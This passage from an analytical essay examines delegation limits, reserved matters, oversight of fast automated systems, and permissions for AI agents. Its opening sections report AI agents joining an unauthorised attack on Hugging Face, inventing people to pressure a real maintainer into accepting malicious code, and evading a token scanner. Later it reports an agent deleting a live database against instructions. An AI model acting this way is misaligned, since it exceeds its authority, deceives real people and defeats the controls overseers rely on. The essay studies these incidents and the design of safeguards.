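OpenAI and METR differ on the motive. OpenAI's report describes agents that looked for solutions online instead of doing the task. METR's investigators had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, classify the motives of 100 participants who joined in the busiest hour. The agents tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts. They labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 participants and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

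The difference matters for classifying the decision. An agent that steals a solution takes a shortcut to its assigned result, whereas a method for deceiving the scorer would be useful on any task. Sixty-six of the 100 also showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which is close to what Omohundro predicted about resources. But 21 mentioned helping their peers, which his argument doesn't predict. Some agents risked or ended their own attempts so that others could learn from the result, which put the subgoal above the task it was supposed to serve.

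The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one agent refused to join. Another asked the group for permission to email a real researcher and dropped the idea when one of them objected. The agents could recognize that a choice needed approval, but they sought it from each other. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

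OpenAI attributes part of the behaviour to training, which sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. It also says that a shortcut can be what a user wants, which makes the boundary hard to draw. In later tests, running the models with the instructions and software that customers get could cut their tendency to break into systems during these problems more than a hundredfold. That suggests clear standing instructions help a lot, although these agents had ignored a clear instruction about which flaw to use.

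### AISI's 122 runs

Later that month AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, across seven models, in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model in 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

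In the worst case, an agent adopted the goal of getting malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Most of the 19 actions came from one line of activity, and later agents reused material that an earlier one had left for them, so the 10 runs are not 10 independent cases.

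The agents had fewer instructions than those at OpenAI. AISI hadn't told them not to deceive people or which uses of the internet were acceptable, because it had assumed that well-trained models didn't need to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved this way with correct instructions.

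The security writer Bruce Schneier discusses the report in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) and calls such conduct "genie behavior". A genie grants a wish as worded, but in a way the wisher never wanted. The name suits AISI's case better than OpenAI's, because AISI's instruction left out a great deal, while OpenAI's agents had a rule, broke it, and looked for a way to hide that they had.

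AISI can't say whether the agent thought the people were real. Anthropic had the same uncertainty about its own incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was not. An agent with such a mistaken belief may have intended less of what it did, but the maintainer still had to deal with the code.

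### Whether adopting a subgoal is strategic

One could object that every plan contains subgoals. A driver delivering bread to a hotel needs fuel, so he adopts the subgoal of reaching a petrol station. If that makes him a strategist, so is everyone who carries out a plan, and the term no longer distinguishes strategy from tactics.

Compare his stop with the agents' decision to break into Hugging Face:

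| Criterion | The driver stops for fuel | The agents attack Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Serves the delivery | Serves passing the test, but also sets an aim for hundreds of agents |
| Scope | One van | One test at OpenAI, and part of another company |
| Time | Ten minutes | About three days |
| Effect | Almost none | Large |
| Commitment | The price of a tank | OpenAI can't undo the intrusion |
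| Assignment by rule | Within the job | Outside the instructions |

The time criterion doesn't separate the two cases, since three days would put the attack near the bottom of Jaques's scale. The purpose criterion is unclear because the same aim can be both an end and a means, as in war. Effect, commitment and rule all separate the cases, but the agent can't yet know the effect when it decides, and a rule works only if somebody has thought to write one.

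A more practical test is whether the subgoal commits the principal to something that the task did not. This means comparing what she is bound to afterwards with what she would have been bound to if the agent had done the task in any way she could reasonably expect. The bakery expects to pay for fuel, so the driver's stop adds no commitment. If he signs a three-year contract with the petrol station to get a discount, he commits the bakery to something that no delivery required. OpenAI expected its agents to attack a target program, but it didn't expect to have to answer to another company for a break-in. Similarly, the deceptive agent made AISI answerable to strangers.

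This meets the objection because most subgoals pass the test and only a few need approval. An agent could also apply the test, at least roughly, before it acts, without knowing whether the attack would succeed. But the test depends on what the principal could reasonably expect, so it is vague when the task is vague. Somebody also has to decide how large an added commitment must be to count as strategy, because some are trivial. For example, a caretaker who breaks a window to put out a fire commits the owner to a new pane of glass, but nobody would call that strategy.

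Subgoals that weaken supervision need extra care because they can bind a principal in ways that are easy to miss. If a model keeps itself running for another few minutes when its principal wants to stop it, she is bound by whatever it does next. If it tampers with the record of its work, she may rely on that record and approve things she would have refused. These subgoals should fail the test even if nothing else goes wrong.

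The test is much weaker on specification. The junior engineer had to commit her company to some file format, because storing customer records required one. The rail manager has to spend the money on something, and either project will bind the firm for years. Both are choosing among commitments the task called for rather than adding new ones, and that choice may matter more than many additions would.

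In these cases it is better to ask whether the principal would care which option the agent picked if she saw the options side by side. The rail manager can ask his directors whether they mean deaths or incidents, and they could answer in a few minutes. But he can ask only because he has noticed that the instruction has two meanings. A manager who has always counted incidents may resurface the platforms and sincerely report that he has improved safety as instructed.

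## Reserved matters and delegation schedules: boundaries set by rule

Many organisations list who may decide what, so that they don't have to rely on a delegate, such as the rail manager, to notice when he should ask. A reserved matter is a decision that a rule keeps for a named higher body, even if someone else has general authority to act. A delegation schedule is a table showing which office-holder may approve what. Both use the criterion of assignment by rule.

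### A board's list

Moonpig, a British company that sells greeting cards online, lists the decisions reserved for its board in its *Schedule of Matters Reserved to the Board* (2026). The schedule defines some by subject, such as entering a new line of business or mortgaging the company's assets, and others by a financial threshold. The board must approve any contract worth more than £12 million and any closure of activities that bring in more than 5 percent of turnover.

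The people who wrote the list presumably considered purpose, scope and commitment. Once the list existed, a manager with a £13 million contract no longer had to ask whether the contract was strategic.

Moonpig chooses these figures itself. It raised the limit from £10 million to £12 million in February 2024, so an £11 million contract needed the board's approval that January but, on its value alone, did not in March. Companies choose very different figures. Future plc's *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2025) reserves lawsuits costing more than £100,000, while Moonpig's limit for lawsuits is £12 million, although Future, a magazine publisher, has the larger revenue.

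A list also needs a rule for decisions it doesn't mention. Under Santander UK's *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2023), the chief executive can decide anything that the board and its committees haven't reserved, within set limits. The opposite default, where a delegate may do only what the list permits, is safer when the delegate might do something unexpected, but it produces many more requests for permission.

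Moonpig's board protects itself against omissions by also reserving any other decision "likely to have a material impact on the Group from any perspective". The *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2026) of Mitie, a British facilities management company, has nearly the same clause. It often uses "material" without a figure, though it refers managers to a separate register of limits. Such a clause can cover a decision that nobody foresaw, but the manager who wants to go ahead is usually the first to judge whether the impact is material.

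### One request, four possible approvers

Who can approve a purchase can depend on what an organisation counts towards its value. The University of Surrey's *Scheme of Delegation* (2025) counts tax and the whole life of a project, together with "any associated contracts". For purchases within an agreed budget, a member of the Executive Board can approve up to £500,000, the chief financial officer up to £2 million, the chief operating officer up to £5 million, and the vice-chancellor and Executive Board up to £10 million. The university's governing council decides anything larger, and local procedures cover purchases below £100,000.

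Suppose the biology department wants to rent a system for storing microscope images, at £90,000 a year for five years. Another firm will install the cables and servers for £1.25 million. Value added tax is 20 percent.

| What the department counts | Amount | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| One year's rent | £90,000 | Whoever local procedures name |
| One year's rent with tax | £108,000 | A member of the Executive Board |
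| Five years' rent with tax | £540,000 | The chief financial officer |
| Five years' rent and the installation, with tax | £2,040,000 | The chief operating officer |

The last row is the correct one, but finding it takes careful reading because the amount isn't the only test. If the department had no budget for the system, the request would go to the Executive Board whatever the amount. Surrey also has a general rule that sends transactions between £1 million and £5 million to the Executive Board, but it applies only where the tables don't provide otherwise.

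### Splitting an order

A manager at Moonpig who wanted £15 million of warehouse machinery could not avoid board approval by splitting the purchase into contracts of £8 million and £7 million. Neither would exceed the limit for a single contract, but the board also reserves any "series of related commitments" worth more than £12 million in total.

He might reply that the two contracts aren't related, especially if he bought the conveyor belts from one maker in March and the sorting machines from another in October. Moonpig's schedule doesn't define "related". The University of Bath's *Policy on authority limits* (2024) also uses the word, sending any "group of related items" costing more than £10,000 to the director of finance.

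Some organisations replace the word with a number:

- NHSBT's *Summary of Financial Delegated Limits* (2026), a draft from the body that runs England's blood service, treats an agency worker as never having left if a manager rehires him in the same role within three months.
- Glasgow Caledonian University's *Delegated Authority & Contracts Policy* (2024), also a draft, requires higher approval to create or abolish more than 30 posts in one action or more than 100 in a financial year.
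- At the Texas A&M University System, the board must approve any amendment that exceeds 10 percent of the value of a contract it originally approved, unless it has agreed an exception.

These rules are easier to apply but also easier to get around. The agency worker can return after three months and a day. Glasgow Caledonian's principal could abolish 100 posts in four rounds of 25, then start again the next year. If Texas A&M's officials look at each amendment separately, five amendments of 9 percent would add 45 percent to a contract without another vote.

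Lift Schools, which runs schools in England, forbids staff to get round spending rules "deliberately or unintentionally" by splitting invoices or contracts. Attempting to avoid a limit may lead to disciplinary action. Including unintentional splitting is sensible, because a limit protects the budget only if it applies to the total, whatever the buyer intended. The purchasing software lost its firm a second supplier without any intent to avoid a limit. But the prohibition provides no way to total the orders, and a buyer who splits them by accident won't know to report it.

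### Small sums and large commitments

Surrey's scheme sends riskier transactions to a committee because the value of a transaction is sometimes a poor guide to its risk. Glasgow Caledonian requires staff to refer a decision upwards if it exceeds the university's appetite for risk, even when the amount of money is within their limit.

A limit based on money would have let the bakery salesman sign his ten-year exclusivity promise to a café. Under NHSBT's draft, the promise would probably have gone to the chief financial officer and then the chief executive. The draft requires this for "high risk" sales contracts, whatever the price, and lists exclusivity among the features likely to make a contract high risk. The rule works because anyone who reads the contract can see the exclusivity clause. It would not apply to the junior engineer's choice of file format, which involved no contract and no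 payment.

Rules that apply regardless of value also catch trivial cases. NHSBT needs approval from the health department's director of communications to spend anything on advertising. Moonpig's board reserves for itself the decision on any purchase of shares in a listed company, which on a literal reading includes a single share. An occasional trivial referral does little harm, but if there are many, the people approving them may stop reading them, and the rule would then give no protection.

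### How a court decides what is on the list

The Scotland Act 1998 works like Santander's schedule. The UK Parliament reserved certain matters for itself, and the Scottish Parliament may generally legislate on the rest. A Scottish law is invalid to the extent that it "relates to" a reserved matter. Under the Act, courts decide this by looking at the law's purpose, taking into account its effect in all the circumstances, and they require "more than a loose or consequential connection".

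Purpose and effect, two of the criteria for calling a decision strategic, are therefore also used to interpret lists of reserved matters. In 2012, for example, the UK Supreme Court upheld a Scottish ban on displaying cigarettes in shops, which Imperial Tobacco had challenged because the sale of goods to consumers is largely reserved. The ban affected how shops sold cigarettes, but its purpose was to improve public health by discouraging smoking.

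Ten years later the court considered a draft bill for a referendum on Scottish independence. The reserved matters include the UK Parliament and the Union of Scotland and England. Before the ruling, SPICe Spotlight (2022), the Scottish Parliament's research blog, explained that a narrow reading of "relates to" would permit the bill and a broad one would not.

The UK Supreme Court's full judgment (2022) sets out the case for the narrow reading. The argument is that the bill's stated purpose was only to find out what people in Scotland thought, that a vote for independence would change no law, and that judges shouldn't guess how the UK Parliament would respond.

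The court unanimously rejected this argument. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Reference by the Lord Advocate of devolution issues* (2022), a summary of its reasons, judges may consider what a law's sponsors want as well as the effect of its words. The referendum was about ending the Union. The relevant effects didn't have to be legal, and a lawful vote on independence would have important political consequences whichever side won. The bill therefore related to both reserved matters.

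The argument about purpose resembles the one about the soldier's tree and the peace, because asking for people's views was both an end in itself and a means to independence. The court considered a more distant purpose than the one stated in the bill. That seems right, since otherwise a legislature could avoid any reservation by describing its purpose narrowly enough. But it gives judges considerable freedom to decide how distant a purpose to consider.

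The Scottish government got the court's answer before it introduced the bill. Its own code barred it from doing so unless the Lord Advocate, its chief legal adviser, was satisfied that the bill was within the Scottish Parliament's powers. If there had been no way to ask the court, her doubts could have stopped a lawful bill. A firm can reduce the same problem by letting staff ask whether a matter is reserved before they prepare a full proposal. The UK can also change the list of reserved matters, as it did in 2013 to allow the 2014 referendum.

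### Important decisions that nobody listed

American and German courts have gone further and reserved important decisions for the legislature without a list. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a climate rule that would have moved electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Environmental Protection Agency based the rule on its power to require the "best system of emission reduction". The U.S. Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress in extraordinary cases because of the economic and political significance of the power it claims.

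President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the law didn't authorise tariffs.

In the Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's tariffs, six justices agreed that a power to regulate imports doesn't include a power to tax them, according to the law firm Venable (2026). Only three of the six used the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) reports that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that applied it. These three added that Congress would be expected to hand over its "power of the purse" clearly. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson relied on ordinary reading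 of the statute. King, Farah and Clark's headline that day, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (2026), therefore overstates the doctrine's role.

Roberts also rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergencies. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports his view that courts should be sceptical when a government uses an alleged emergency to take over Congress's powers. This warning is useful to anyone who delegates, because whoever declares an emergency often gains authority from it.

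Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held since the 1970s that parliament must itself decide "essential" matters, above all those affecting basic rights. In 1978 it said that permitting nuclear power was such a matter because of its far-reaching effects, and that the existing atomic energy law was sufficient. In 2003 it ruled that a state needed a statute to stop a teacher from wearing a headscarf. But in 1998 it let education ministers introduce new spelling rules in schools without a statute. The reform was bitterly controversial, but the court held that controversy alone doesn't make a question essential.

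The obvious objection is that "major" and "essential" are as vague as "strategic". Illinois Lawyer Now's *Major Questions Doctrine Gets Shape* (2026) complained that the earlier decision let courts use the doctrine whenever they liked, "since just about everything is a major question", though it found the tariff opinions more helpful. German lawyers joke that a matter is essential if the Constitutional Court thinks so. Judges who accept the American doctrine also disagree about what it is. According to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, Barrett treats it as part of reading a law in context, which doesn't always require an explicit statement from Congress, while Roberts combines context, common sense and the structure of the constitution.

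According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, most of the justices require more than significance to trigger the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia*, for instance, Roberts also objected that the agency had found its new power in a little-used part of the law. Such further requirements narrow the doctrine but don't give it a clear boundary.

Neither word lets an official sort decisions in advance, as the objection says, but the doctrines can still help when it is unclear what somebody has authority to do. The more is at stake, the clearer the authority should be, and applying this principle doesn't require an exact point at which a question becomes major. A buyer told to get the "lowest cost" could reason that the instruction doesn't clearly permit leaving the factory with only one supplier, and ask before doing so.

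He would first have to notice this was happening. In the tariff case, small businesses and several states sued because they had been harmed. A supplier that gradually loses orders usually has no right to them, and may have no reason to explain to the customer what its closure would mean.

### Military approvals

Armed forces reserve some decisions by type and others by number. In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, and many of the weapons have coded locks, so the rule doesn't depend entirely on obedience. President Eisenhower made an exception to this rule by secretly giving some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him.

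A rule for conventional strikes can set the boundary at an estimated number of civilian deaths. Michael Gordon of the *New York Times* reported in July 2003 that during the invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and the secretary approved them all. The approvals may have been a formality, or commanders may have proposed only strikes they could justify. The limit applied to each strike separately, so ten strikes expected to kill 25 civilians each, or 250 in total, would not have needed the secretary's approval under this rule.

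### Permissions for AI agents

Companies that build AI agents have adopted similar rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users specify which actions it may take freely, which it must ask about and which it may never take, with prohibitions overriding permissions. OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, was designed to ask the user before consequential steps such as making a purchase.

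Spending limits work like a delegation schedule with a single row. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets a shopper sign a digital "mandate" before an agent shops alone. The mandate can state what the agent may buy, the highest price and a deadline. A shop or bank can then check the purchase against the mandate without trusting the agent's account of what the shopper wanted.

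Delegation between agents makes this harder. In "Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents" (2025), Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed that agents carry credentials showing who delegated what to them. "Intelligent AI Delegation" (2026), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero, argues for passing on only the permissions that a subtask needs. Sub-agents' spending also has to come out of one shared total. Otherwise, an agent with a $10,000 limit could give each of ten sub-agents the same limit, and they could spend $100,000 between them. Moonpig adds related contracts together for the same reason.

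A limit can be an instruction or a barrier, and the difference matters a great deal. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that the protection no longer depended on the agent following an instruction. Barriers can fail too, as when the OpenAI model split an access token in two to get it past a scanner, much as a manager splits an order to stay under his approval limit.

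Anthropic warned in October 2025 that people who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they are approving. It reported that confining Claude Code to permitted files and network connections cut approval requests by 84 percent in its own use. The figure doesn't show that people judged the remaining requests better.

### Rules for the purchasing software

Suppose the firm with two suppliers had put modern controls on its purchasing software. The software may spend up to $10,000 an order and $1.5 million a month, and needs approval before it uses a new supplier or signs a contract longer than a year. An auditor could check every order against these limits without knowing anything about the firm's strategy. Two auditors would nearly always agree, which is an advantage over asking them whether the software had been making strategic decisions.

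The software could have passed this audit every month while the second supplier was losing its business. Adding related orders together, as Surrey and Moonpig do, wouldn't have helped either, because the factory was buying about as many components as before but dividing the orders differently between suppliers.

A rule requiring the software to ask a manager before either supplier's share of the orders fell below 30 percent would have worked. Such a rule is as precise as a spending limit and as easy to audit. It would sometimes interrupt a manager unnecessarily, perhaps because a supplier had closed for a two-week holiday, but keeping a second supplier would be worth the interruptions. To write the rule, though, somebody at the firm would have had to realise that the supplier's share mattered and have some idea of how small it could safely become.

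## How a fast system could cross the boundary unnoticed

A firm that knows a supplier's share matters can still find out too late that the share has collapsed, if its software works much faster than its managers check. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described this danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined an automatic bottle factory set only to maximise output. The owner may go bankrupt from the stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener argued that people can in theory always criticise a machine's work, but their criticism may come long after it could have helped.

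Applied to strategy and tactics, the argument goes like this:

1. Many small decisions can add up to a strategic change.
2. No single one of them triggers a check.
3. Supervisors look at the work only at intervals.
4. A faster system changes more between one look and the next.
5. So a strategic change can be complete before any supervisor sees it.

### Small decisions that add up

Human decisions alone can illustrate the first premise. In the 1950s a passenger railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) tells how travellers who found it slow and uncomfortable went by car, bus or plane when they could, and were dismayed when the railway closed the line in May 1959. On each journey they had chosen only how to travel, not whether Ithaca should have a railway, but the company had to make that second choice all at once.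 The economist Alfred Kahn, who taught at Cornell University in Ithaca, called this the "tyranny of small decisions".

Small decisions often don't add up to anything, though, because those that push in different directions mostly cancel out, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems. The premise therefore holds only if most of the decisions push the same way, as the purchasing software's orders did, and if their combined effect can reach a point where later decisions can't reverse it.

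### The purchasing case in numbers

Suppose the factory's two suppliers each start with half the orders, and either will close its production line if its share falls below 20 percent. The purchasing software places 130 orders a day at €500 each. Managers must approve any order above €50,000. Each order is a hundredth of that limit, so the second premise easily holds. After every order, the software moves 1/130 of a percentage point of the split to the cheaper supplier, or one point a day.

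The more expensive supplier starts with 65 orders a day. By day 30 it has 26, exactly 20 percent of all orders. The next day its share falls below 20 percent and it closes its line. If the managers review purchasing every 90 days, their first review comes two months too late to prevent the closure.

Suppose a slower buyer places 13 orders a day at €5,000 each. He spends the same €65,000 a day and moves the split by the same small step after each order, so the share falls by only a tenth of a percentage point a day and takes 300 days to reach 20 percent. His managers review the share three times before then and see 41, 32 and 23 percent.

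The number of reviews that come in time is G/(rT), rounded down, where G is the distance to the point of no return, r is the change per day and T is the number of days between reviews. For the software this is 30/(1 × 90), or a third, which rounds down to none. For the slower buyer it is 30/(0.1 × 90), or 3.3. A firm can get the same result by speeding up its reviews:

| Change per day | Time between reviews | Share at each review before the line closes |
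|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 90 days | No review in time |
| 0.1 point | 90 days | 41, 32 and 23 percent |
| 1 point | 9 days | 41, 32 and 23 percent |

So the outcome depends on how fast the system moves relative to the review interval and the point of no return. If the supplier could reopen its line within a week, the late review would do little harm. The outcome also depends on luck, because if the shift starts at a random time in the quarter, the chance that a review falls within the 30 days is one in three.

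The bottom two rows of the table aren't quite equivalent, because managers also need time to act. After the review that shows 23 percent, the slower buyer's managers have 30 days left, while the software's managers have three. If managers need two weeks to agree on a new purchasing policy, the last of the nine-day reviews comes too late to help.

The fourth premise needs a qualification. A system changes more between looks if it makes more or bigger decisions in that time, not if it makes the same decisions faster and then waits. Software that places all its orders in one second each morning, for example, shifts the split no faster than software that spreads the same orders over the day.

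A slow change can also go unnoticed. If the slower buyer's managers had read quarterly reports comparing spending with the budget, they would have seen good news three times, because costs were falling. Intel's leaders had about four years to notice that Intel was no longer mainly a memory company. The third premise should therefore be about how often supervisors look at the quantity that is changing, which may be much less often than they look at the work.

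### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its customers' share orders to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the U.S. stock-market regulator, a technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that activated it. The old program had counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the program. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders it made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second.

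Knight's senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened. But the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell the source of the new one, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program on those as well.

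The Knight case is good evidence that a fast system can do enormous damage while people are watching it. Knight lost about $10 million per minute of trading, so the time it took to understand the fault cost far more than the time it took to notice it. The case is much weaker evidence about strategy and tactics, because the trades came from a malfunction, whereas each of the purchasing software's orders was reasonable on its own. The fault crossed the boundary only by the effect criterion, since it left Knight short of capital, and the firm's parent company merged with another trading company within a year.

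### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Israel had already used its own targeting systems, such as Gospel and Lavender, for years. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the American total at more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day on average. That agrees with an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks.

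Each target may now require far fewer people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003.

It is less clear how closely anyone examined each target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, as DefenseScoop reported. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also rejects the claim that AI has removed people from these decisions. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't measure how long each review took, because many people worked at once and had prepared targets beforehand.

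But the argument from speed can hold even if people approve every strike. The decisions that Cooper reserved for people are all about individual strikes. An officer can correctly approve the nine-thousandth target without having any reason to ask whether the earlier strikes brought the war's aims closer.

Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. diplomat, thinks leaders neglected this question. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that they had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Cooper maintains that the campaign achieved its military objectives in under forty days, which may be true even if the war's political aims remain out of reach.

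None of this shows that speed caused the campaign to cross the boundary between strategy and tactics unnoticed. The Trump administration had openly demanded an overwhelming air assault, and the military published its strike totals. O'Connor also compares the shortage of targets with remarks by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven was in use. A government can mistake destruction for progress even in a slower campaign, though Maven may have let this one destroy more before recognizing the mistake.

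The campaign's worst known error tells us more about the second premise. On the first day, two American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry blame an accumulation of smaller decisions:

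- The targeting database still listed the site as a military compound, although satellite images had shown changes there for almost a decade. An analyst noted them in 2019, but in a system that did not feed the database.
- Preparing lists of proposed targets, which includes assessing how they fit the operation's objectives, had taken staff hours in past conflicts. Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.
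- Central Command had reduced its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the school.

The second item is the most relevant to strategy, because a staff connects single strikes with the purpose of the operation when it fits targets to objectives. If the officials are right, the steps Maven shortened included the one where somebody might have questioned that purpose. But their account is anonymous and incomplete, and the database error or the staff cuts might have led to the same strike even at a slower pace. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* adds that the available reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school by itself.

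### How long AI agents work alone

The third premise, that supervisors check in only at intervals, was already official thinking before the Iran war. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. The data on how long these intervals last is better for civilian agents.

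Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the programming agent Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median is about 45 seconds, but the longest runs grew quickly. In late September 2025, one run in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell slightly.

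People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of runs compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that they have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. That seems plausible, although they may also be giving the agent harder tasks.

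In most uses of this product, then, a person returns within a minute, so the third premise looks weak. It is stronger for background software, such as a purchasing system, that may run for weeks without human input. The figures are also several months old and don't cover other companies' systems, such as OpenAI's long-running model. Whether 45 minutes is a long time depends on the system, since Knight's router lost $460 million within that time.

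Frequent contact with a system doesn't guarantee that anyone sees what its actions add up to, either. A programmer may read every function that an agent writes without asking how many programs now depend on one file format. Anthropic's data on its other customers has a similar gap. Only 0.8 percent of the agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, but Anthropic had to examine the actions in isolation and couldn't reconstruct how they combined. The purchasing software would probably have looked safe by this measure, because a firm can usually cancel a €500 order.

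### Records, alarms and automatic reviews

Software ought to be easier to supervise than people in one respect, because it can record the time, price and supplier of every order. The firm can then recalculate each supplier's share after every order with almost no extra work. An alarm set at 30 percent would go off on day 20, ten days before the share fell to 20 percent. If the software ran ten times faster, the alarm would go off on day 2, and the managers' main problem would be reacting quickly enough.

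This defeats the argument wherever somebody has identified the right quantity in advance and attached a working alarm to it. Knight had no working alarm. Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails before the market opened, with an error message that named the disused program, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it triggered neither an alarm nor a stop, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit. Any competent firm could fix this, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

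Choosing which quantity to measure is hard, because people tend to measure whatever went wrong last time. In October 2011, Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend test. The firm tightened the controls on that system but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders.

A firm could instead put alarms on everything it records. If it tracks 1,000 quantities, and each has a 1 percent chance of looking abnormal by accident on any day, staff would get about ten false alarms a day and might soon treat them as Knight's staff treated the e-mails. The alarms also wouldn't cover some important quantities that the firm doesn't record, such as how much cash the second supplier has left.

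A more ambitious answer is to automate the review. A second program could read every order as the first one places it, reducing the review interval to almost nothing. Palantir did something like this after the Minab strike, when it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Before the strike, though, some of Central Command's staff had expected Maven to flag stale information, for reasons that remain unclear. Believing in an automatic review that doesn't exist may be worse than knowing there is none, because people then check less carefully themselves.

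Even a reliable check of this kind works on one target at a time. It might have saved the school, but it couldn't have shown whether 13,000 strikes were achieving what the government wanted. To catch a strategic change, an automated reviewer has to judge which combinations of actions matter, so it needs a criterion for what is strategic. If the firm gave its reviewer the same instruction as the purchasing software, the reviewer would have no basis for rejecting any of the orders.

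The reviewer would also need a much longer record than the buyer. Wiener, writing about machines that play chess and draughts, distinguished the levels of tactics, strategy, and the considerations that should determine strategy. He thought each level required studying much more of the past than the one below. A reviewer can check one order against a price list, but would need weeks of orders and some knowledge of how suppliers behave to see that a relationship with a supplier is ending.

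Still, the reviewer's task is easier than that of a manager who must settle the firm's strategy, because it only has to refer doubtful cases to a person, and some unnecessary referrals are acceptable. The firm could apply a version of Ghemawat's commitment criterion by having the reviewer list, every few days, the options the firm had a month ago and is about to lose. A language model might well list the second supplier, even if nobody had told it to watch suppliers' shares, because it is common knowledge that companies close production lines that have too little work. Before relying on such a reviewer, the firm would need to test it on past cases where the loss became obvious only later, and count how many it missed.
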